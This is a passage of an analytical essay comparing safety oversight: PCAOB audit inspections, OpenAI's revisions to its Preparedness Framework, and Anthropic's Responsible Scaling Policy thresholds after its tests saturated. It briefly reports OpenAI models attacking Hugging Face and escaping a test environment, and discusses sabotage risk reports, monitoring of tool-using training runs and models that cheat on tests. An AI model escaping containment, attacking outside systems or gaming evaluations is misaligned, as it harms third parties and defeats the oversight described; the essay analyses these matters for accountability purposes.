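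The mix of firms inspected is a further problem with the rate for all firms. The Big Four audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the stock market's value, but they supplied only 255 of the more than 800 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2024. The PCAOB says that its selections are not a representative sample and cautions that results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms.

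A company's accounts can be right even when the audit was deficient. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) looked at the share of companies that later had to correct a material error in their accounts. They found that this share had been relatively low since 2007, compared with the common 5 percent threshold for audit risk. Of the 20 audit committee members they interviewed (the company directors who oversee the auditors), 19 considered audit quality in the market strong. If most companies' accounts are right to begin with, a thin audit will usually do no visible harm. But this measure includes only errors that somebody eventually found. In one of PwC's six deficient audits in 2025, the auditors missed that the client had wrongly classified some convertible debt as long-term. The client discovered the error separately from the inspection and had to restate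 its accounts.

### The fall to 8 percent

The Big Four's rate fell from 20 to 8 percent in a single year, which is too large a drop to explain by chance. Inspecting fewer audits or choosing more of them at random didn't cause it either, since both numbers were almost unchanged from 2024.

The firms say their work improved. EY, whose rate fell from 28 to 5 percent, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB had already attributed part of the 2024 improvement to more work in person, more training for junior staff and closer supervision. If these explanations are right, extra resources improved the audits, which fits the surveys.

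During this period, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required a substantial reduction in its staff, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The article calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. It adds that the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. The author thinks some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings that its staff had proposed, but admits that this is speculation.

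International results give the sceptics some support. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that a 2025 survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions showed an increase since 2022 in listed-company audits with at least one finding. The comparison is loose because those regulators inspect other firms under other rules. Audit firms have made the opposite complaint about the regulator. A press report reposted by caalley, a website for Indian accountants, says they argued privately that the rise in deficiencies after the pandemic partly reflected inspectors picking up minor errors they would previously have let pass.

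Either way, the rate depends on how strict the inspectors are as well as how good the audits are. Outsiders can't easily separate the two, because the law keeps draft reports and the firms' objections confidential. But client companies' audit committees can ask their auditor which findings were in the draft but not in the final report, since the PCAOB allows firms to share the unpublished findings with them.

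## OpenAI's testing time and its Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI tests its models against a safety framework that it wrote and can revise, whereas audit firms can't rewrite the rules that the PCAOB uses to inspect their audits. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023 and a second in April 2025, so anyone can compare them to see how the intended scope of its tests changed. It is harder to find out what its testers did and how long they had, because much of the evidence comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

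### The 2023 standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) deals with catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI chose four categories to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Persuasion included deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). Autonomy included a model's ability to copy itself, adapt and carry out AI research. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category and keep looking for dangers missing from the list.

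OpenAI promised to test its models before, during and after training, often enough to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever a model's "effective compute" more than doubled. Effective compute is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in the algorithms.

Testers would first examine each model without its safeguards, looking for the worst case they knew of. They would use carefully written prompts and copies of the model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. For biological weapons, they could train a copy on specialised virology data and measure how much more help it could give. They would then add the safeguards and repeat the tests. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower in this second round, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

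A dedicated Preparedness team would do this work and send a monthly report to the company's leaders, its board and an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group. Independent outsiders would audit the test results by reproducing them or reviewing the methods, though the advisory group would decide how often. The group would also call for safety drills, ideally at least once a year. OpenAI wanted the drills to cover how its emergency response would withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture".

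Neither version of the framework sets a minimum number of days for testing. Cutting a tester's time from six months to one week is a large loss, but it doesn't break any promise OpenAI made in writing.

### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, has a log of what the company calls key changes. The table compares the two versions and shows which changes the log includes. A change is "narrower" if the new text commits OpenAI to checking less, and "wider" if it commits the company to checking more.

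| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Narrower | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Tracked | Research only | Narrower | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Tracked as one category | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication research only | Narrower | Yes |
| Models that cheat on tests or undermine safeguards | No category of their own | Research only | Wider | Yes |
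| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, and at each doubling of effective compute | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | Narrower | No |
| Fine-tuning for a particular misuse | Part of the tests | Depends on the access attackers would have | Narrower | Not clearly |
| Automated and expert tests | No fixed division | Automated tests for every covered model, expert "deep dives" on request | Different | Yes |
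| Tests after safeguards | Same tests again | Separate assessment of each safeguard | Different | Yes |
| Outside checks on capability tests | Independent audits | Where OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible | Narrower | No |
| Safety drills | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | Given lower priority than continuous attack testing | Narrower | Yes |
| Critical level in cybersecurity | Can exploit flaws in all software projects | Can exploit flaws in many well-protected critical systems | Wider | No |
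| Publishing results | Visible to the board and staff | Public for major releases, including the scope of testing | Wider | No |

For a research category, OpenAI studies the threat and develops tests but doesn't have to assess every covered model against it before release. Moving a subject into a research category therefore reduces the testing required before release, even though some work continues.

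OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would rely on its rules against political manipulation and on investigations of misuse. CyberScoop wrote that those harms would no longer be part of safety testing "on the front end". Investigators may still catch an influence campaign after a model is released, but by then some people will have seen it.

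OpenAI justified downgrading nuclear threats partly on the grounds that researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and that anyone building a weapon would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. The company thought that nobody yet understood the threats from long-range autonomy and self-replication well enough to justify the scrutiny a tracked category gets.

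*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) put the persuasion decision in its headline the next day, so the change of scope was very public. Yet sixteen months later, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) still listed harmful persuasion among the framework's risk areas. Announcing a change once, in a log at the back of a technical document, doesn't guarantee that readers will learn of it.

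### Automated tests and deep dives

The new division between automated and expert testing affects the depth of testing more than any other change. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model. It says these tests measure proxies, and each has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. If a model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group may decide that no further action is needed. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a deep dive, which could include human experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation.

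This is sensible triage if the automated tests are good. But a model could score low on them and still be able to help an attacker in some way they don't measure. Experts would be most likely to notice this, yet the low score is a reason not to consult them. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they wanted proof of damage to Columbia before they would request images of it. OpenAI promised periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, which would help, but it didn't say how often it would do them.

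The company also uses biological tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. It explains in a footnote that it prioritizes biological threats because they are potentially more severe. But a model could improve at chemistry alone without the main tests showing it.

Which models to test also became a matter of judgement. The 2023 rules applied to models during training as well as to those OpenAI planned to release. The 2025 rules apply to any release with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. These include every frontier model (one of the most advanced) that OpenAI plans to release and major AI agents that only its own staff use. Covering internal agents is useful because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it. Smaller updates count if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, which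 may be hard to know before testing.

Much therefore depends on whether OpenAI labels a model "frontier". The day before the revision came out, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, contrasts this with Deep Research, a web-searching tool that OpenAI called a frontier model in a safety report published weeks after the tool's release.

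Two of the other changes could make the checks stronger. OpenAI called it flawed to rerun capability tests on a model with safeguards, which may only show that the model refuses to answer. It proposed testing each safeguard separately, for instance by measuring how much effort it takes to get around the refusals. The company also made the Critical rating in cybersecurity easier to reach. In 2023, one way for a model to reach it was to find and exploit flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which is close to impossible. The 2025 version requires this only for many well-protected critical systems, so the strictest rules apply sooner.

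### From months to days

Four days before the revision, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI now gave testers days instead of months. Goldbach (2025), in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, reproduces the Financial Times article, by Cristina Criddle. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told her that the tests had become less thorough and that both staff and outside groups were short of time. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a model designed for complex reasoning. The sources blamed pressure to keep ahead of competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

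One person testing o3 said that safety testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important, and called the new approach reckless. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete asked about the report a few days later, a spokesperson said it wasn't "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced, and pointed to the new framework.

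Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and OpenAI did not deny that the time had fallen. Other outlets repeated the story but relied on the same eight people. The comparison is rough. It sets the six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI launched before it had a Preparedness Framework, against the shortest period that some testers got for o3. It doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff spent on o3 in total, or what happened with the models in between. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recalls a 2024 report that the safety team had little time to test one of those models, GPT-4o, and that the company sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests had begun.

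OpenAI's defence has some merit, since an automated suite can repeat in a day what once took people weeks. But one GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. Automated tests check for what their designers thought of in advance, so they work well for repeating known tests but are a poor substitute for experts trying things nobody has tried before.

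### Which version of the model

The same article raised the complaint that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints, versions saved partway through development, and then kept improving the model before releasing it. OpenAI's safety reports referred to "near-final" versions. A former member of its technical staff called it bad practice to release a model different from the one evaluated. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models.

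If that is true, little was lost. But according to the article, OpenAI updated the checkpoints to improve their performance and capabilities, and a change large enough to be worth making could also affect a dangerous ability. Readers have to trust that the versions are similar, though OpenAI could settle the question fairly easily by rerunning the automated tests on the released version and publishing both sets of scores.

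The other complaint was about fine-tuning. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models but had done so only in a limited way, on an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives an example. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models.

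Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued this in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He praised OpenAI as the only company that had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, but wrote that its public reports contained limited evidence that it had done so. One reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on release day, because users later build better software around it. The reply was that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't appear to test those either.

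The 2025 revision brought OpenAI's written commitment closer to its practice. It says that testers should match their methods to the access attackers are likely to have, and that fine-tuning is appropriate when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The reasoning is that people who can only use a model through OpenAI's servers can't retrain it freely. That ignores the possibility that someone steals the weights, and it gives up a way of finding abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary use. In the log, OpenAI describes this change as more detail on its approach to elicitation. Obsolete reports that Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see an update. In a post that CyberScoop quotes, he also wrote that dropping a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it. He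 wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped this one.

OpenAI did use fine-tuning later in 2025, to test whether a malicious user could train its model gpt-oss-120b up to the High level. It asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to review its methods. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and described the scope of its review as "intentionally narrow". OpenAI would consider only suggestions that related to catastrophic risk, concerned elicitation or additional tests, needed only data it could get, and could be carried out within 14 business days. These rules excluded a test that would take two months, even if a reviewer thought it was the most important one missing. But METR published the limits along with its findings, which makes the review a good example of declared narrowing.

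### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* summarises the report. Senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its planned public share sale. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

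OpenAI disputed the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

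Both sides describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they disagree about whether that arrangement is still a team. The Next Web also reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. It adds that nobody appeared to have lost a job, which seems to conflict with Engadget's reference to staff cuts.

The dispersal was not entirely new. When an earlier head of Preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in spring 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that the work was already distributed across several teams, while the Safety Advisory Group handled governance. The 2023 framework gave the Preparedness team a long list of duties, but the 2025 version doesn't assign any to it by name. So OpenAI could reorganise the team in 2026 without breaking any written commitment, and outsiders can't use the framework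 to tell whether the team still exists.

The reorganisation's impact on effective scope depends on details that neither side has published. Specialists who sit with the engineers may hear about problems earlier and get them fixed more easily. They may also find it harder to object, since a delay would affect their own colleagues' work. Dangers that combine several fields, such as a model that uses hacking skills to obtain biological data, need someone who looks at all of those fields. OpenAI says that person is Jain. One former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that information about safety procedures inside the company was so divided up that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

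### Astra

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra suggests that its checks did not simply get weaker year after year. On 7 August 2026, the company concluded from preliminary tests that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber ability. According to Help Net Security, it paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that further tests had convinced it that Astra was at the Critical level, the first of its models to receive that rating.

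On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it did smaller experiments. A significant number of Astra jobs also stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

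In the same announcement, OpenAI greatly expanded its automated monitoring for dangerous behaviour by models during development. It had not previously monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model, and for every use of Astra with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use, so saving resources was not the company's only aim.

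There are still reasons for caution about how well the framework worked. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, both thought the models behind the Hugging Face attack already met the Critical definition. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's specific questions, but it implicitly rejected the critics' reading by calling Astra the first model at that level. But the second way a model can qualify as Critical is by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal, and whether those models had met that criterion depended on facts that OpenAI held.

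In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical, and that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But in August 2026, when it had a model that might be Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was still under way. On 1 September OpenAI announced the rating under the existing framework. Some Astra training continued throughout, in the more secure systems. That is consistent with the rule if the new security requirements amount to a Critical standard, but OpenAI hadn't defined that standard in April 2025, so it was free to decide what counted.

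In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for three stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. It takes a broader view of what needs checking than the 2023 framework, which concentrated on what models could do.

### What was announced, and what shortages explain

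OpenAI declared most of the narrowing in its written framework. It announced that it had dropped persuasion, nuclear threats and yearly drills, and gave its reasons. Its change log left out three other reductions in testing: the removal of the compute trigger, the limits on fine-tuning and the weaker promise of outside audits. Both versions of the framework are public, so it would be unfair to call these changes secret, but readers can find them only by comparing the two, and specialists like Adler are the most likely to do so.

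The public learned of the shorter testing periods and the reorganisation of the Preparedness team from the press. OpenAI's reports mentioned the use of checkpoints, or near-final versions, but a newspaper had to explain why that mattered. OpenAI itself disclosed the gaps in its monitoring, though only after models had escaped a test environment. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), but in its own announcement it named the incident as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

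Of the shortages, time is the best-supported cause. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that more frequent releases required evaluations that could keep up, and the Financial Times's sources described the same pressure from the testers' side. But the company chose the release dates. The newspaper reported that OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, so it could have paid for more testers, or waited, if it had been willing to let a competitor go first. OpenAI's deadlines resemble the date NASA set for Node 2 more than the limits on an audit firm that would lose money on extra hours.

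Cost may explain the limited fine-tuning. People familiar with such tests told the Financial Times that they required outside experts, special data sets, engineers and computing power. OpenAI instead said that there was no agreed recipe for such tests. It attributed its treatment of nuclear threats to a lack of access to classified material. It did not mention money, staff or time when explaining why it dropped persuasion.

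The evidence on staff is thinner. Obsolete lists departures by senior safety staff in 2024 and cites a Fortune report that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. But Superalignment was a research team and did not run the tests in the Preparedness Framework. Neither the Financial Times's account, as relayed by Engadget and The Next Web, nor OpenAI's denial gives a headcount for the Preparedness team from before or after July 2026.

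## Anthropic's capability thresholds after its tests were saturated

In its framework, OpenAI mainly changed which dangers it tracked and how closely it tested for them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept tracking the danger that AI might take over the work of AI research, but its models became so good at the tests that their scores no longer showed whether the models were below the threshold. Anthropic came to rely more on its staff's opinions, and later on estimates of how fast its models were improving. In November 2026 it said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

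### How a test becomes saturated

A test is saturated once models pass nearly every item on it. Suppose a company sets a threshold at the ability to do a junior researcher's job, and tests its models on 40 programming tasks that each take an expert a day. A model that completes five of them plainly can't do the job, so evaluators can conclude that it is below the threshold. A model that completes 39 might be able to do the job, or it might fail at any project that lasts a month. Evaluators can't use that score to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, but the score doesn't prove that it has.

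Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, went well past the top of one such test, in which it had to make a program run faster. With an experimental setup, it reached a 427-fold speedup. The pass mark was 100-fold, and Anthropic treated 300-fold as equal to about 40 hours of expert work. The model could therefore do at least a week's work on a well-defined problem, but the result is weak evidence of whether it could choose which problems were worth that much work.

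To replace a saturated test, a company needs tasks that take weeks or months. Someone has to write them, and experts have to attempt them so that evaluators know how hard they are. In biology, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

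Outside testers have a similar problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Asking employees what they think of a model they already use is much quicker and cheaper than such testing.

### The policy from 2023 to 2026

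Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version grouped the required safeguards into increasingly strict sets called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank.

The table is based on Anthropic's online version history (2026) and the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

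| Version | Main changes to what Anthropic checks or promises |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests every three months, with fixed rules for elicitation and safety margins |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements; first threshold for AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds for AI research: fully automating entry-level work, and dramatically speeding up progress |
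| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months; end of the unconditional pledge to hold back unsafe models |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" means the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold requires overall progress to speed up |

When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also reported four ways in which it had fallen short of its own rules in the first year:

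- It finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, which on one reading of the text it should have done.
- It ran some tests without basic elicitation techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best, or prompting it to reason step by step.
- It had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required.

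The three-day delay hardly matters. The missing elicitation is more serious because it makes any low score weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's capabilities was low, and said it had recorded the gaps in an internal report and now tracked them systematically.

Anthropic responded to the delay by doubling the interval between tests to six months. It said the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Testing less often but more thoroughly could easily be an improvement. But the same version also dropped a rule that testers should use 1 percent of compute on elicitation, and replaced it with a general requirement to match attackers' likely effort. With less frequent tests and no fixed measure of their depth, it became harder for outsiders to check whether the tests were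 more thorough.

The current policy sets a schedule for reports rather than for tests. In addition to regular Risk Reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also promises one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Both duties depend on Anthropic's judgement, much as OpenAI's depend on what it calls a frontier model.

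The May 2025 change reduced the range of people that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing models. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded one, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). In AI research, its concern was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft. These arguments are reasonable, and Anthropic published them, but it relaxed the standard in the same month that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards and had to meet that standard.

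### The end of the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

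Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has developed, or will soon develop, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and it would delay until it matched those measures. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any other case.

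In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who developed the idea of such policies with METR recalls that the first goal was to create a "forcing function", a rule that would make developers work urgently on reducing risk. A rule that applies only when competitors are far behind, or equally careful, puts much less pressure on a company in a close race. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, said that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

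The change could also make people more honest about test results. If a company has to stop work whenever its testers find that a model has crossed a threshold, everyone involved has a strong reason to find that it hasn't. That reason is weaker now, but a finding that a model has crossed a threshold also has less effect.

### Automated research in the system cards

When developers release a new model, they publish a system card describing how they tested it. Anthropic had two capability thresholds for AI research when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The lower one was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The table shows the evidence on AI research across later system cards.

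| Model | Main evidence | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Hard programming problems, two sets of research tasks, staff survey | Not crossed, but getting harder to rule out |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mostly saturated tests, survey of 16 employees | Not crossed |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Tests and comparison with a stronger model | No advance on Anthropic's most capable model |
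| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Comparison with Mythos 5, ability to replace research staff, pace of progress | Not crossed |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times | Not designated as crossing |
| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Ability to replace research staff, pace of progress | Not crossed, but "uncertain" |

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and on two internal sets of research tasks, which included training a language model, forecasting a time series and writing a compiler. These tests were already close to saturation. Anthropic also surveyed employees who used the model heavily. Their median estimate was a doubling of their productivity, and the mean was more than a tripling, so a few must have given very high figures.

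gu-log's blog post *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes the Opus 4.6 card's statement that most automated evaluations "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy". Anthropic then relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees, and acknowledged that ruling out the threshold now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". To compensate, it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

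Anthropic published that report on 10 February 2026 and rewrote the policy two weeks later. Version 3.4 has no threshold for junior work. A model now crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up progress. A model that could do all of a new graduate's work but couldn't lead a project would have crossed the 2025 threshold but wouldn't meet the 2026 test of replacing the whole staff. The policy keeps a separate category for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, which serves some of the lower threshold's purpose. Anthropic also says in the policy that earlier or easier thresholds might be sensible.

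The later cards rely more on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance the frontier. For Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's research abilities were comparable to those of Mythos 5 and that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Comparing models saves effort and is reasonable if the earlier model was properly tested. However, if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it would be wrong about Opus 5 for the same reason.

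### Staff opinion as evidence

Anthropic has argued since 2024 that fixed tests can miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that decision makers get a fuller picture from all the available evidence. Employees' judgement is a useful part of that evidence. A researcher who has worked with a model every day for a month has seen it lose track of a long project or draw a confident conclusion from a broken experiment. A test on which every recent model scores near the maximum doesn't reveal these failures. The researcher also knows what a junior colleague does all day, which someone writing a short programming task has to guess.

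A survey can therefore ask whether the model could do the job, which is almost exactly the right question. But the answers are opinions, and 16 people is a small group. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, up to about one in six of the wider staff could think otherwise, at the 95 percent confidence level. The respondents also work for the company that wants to release the model, and they may know which answer would make the release harder.

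Questions about productivity have a different problem. A model could triple a researcher's output by writing code quickly and still be unable to do the research alone. Earlier work by METR also found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. An employee's enthusiasm for AI may raise their estimate of productivity, while an interest in releasing the model may lower their estimate of whether it could replace anyone. These biases don't necessarily cancel out, since they affect answers to different questions.

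METR (2026) made several of these criticisms in its May review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It found that the survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it. METR noted that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey itself and the internal research tasks.

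In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi wrote that he thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 safeguards, but that its system for deciding had broken down and now ran on "vibes". He added that every other company's system was worse. A company can make the right decision on weak evidence, as the auditors who signed off on steps early often did, but the same process gives less protection when the next model is closer to the threshold.

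METR took part in several of these checks. It reviewed an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Featured Research* page, it takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic and other developers have given it access to models and free use of them. METR depends on the companies it reviews for that access.

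### The test of a twofold acceleration

From 2026, the policy let Anthropic consider the threshold met without assessing whether a model could replace anyone. Anthropic would do so if it observed or expected AI progress at twice the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest pace sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, also had to plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend had to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

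In Anthropic's example of what doubling means, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so the gain has to be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

Under the July 2026 revision, Anthropic does not consider the threshold met if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant or falls. For example, a chip shortage might halve the pace of progress while AI systems doing research doubled it again. The pace would look normal even though AI was doing a great deal of the research. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply stay steady. The exclusion suits that purpose, but it moves the test further from the 2025 question of whether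 AI can do a researcher's work.

The test also describes a company's progress over many months, whereas the older thresholds described what one model could do, so it is hard to use for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release next week. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them has already been done.

In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmark scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval extends well to either side of the threshold of two, so the index alone isn't enough to show whether Anthropic had passed it. METR was confident that faster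 growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

The same investigation shows that productivity surveys are a poor guide to the pace of progress. In informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The 12 and the 1.9 figures could both be accurate, since research also depends on computing power and on experiments that take a fixed time to run. But someone relying only on the survey would have greatly overestimated the acceleration.

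Anthropic also measures how much of its research work AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that by August 2026 Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction, under human oversight, in 26 percent of the work measured, up from less than 1 percent in February. This measure is closer than the acceleration test to the old question about automating a researcher's job. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's own work, and says that no measured area had reached full autonomy.

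### Public and private estimates

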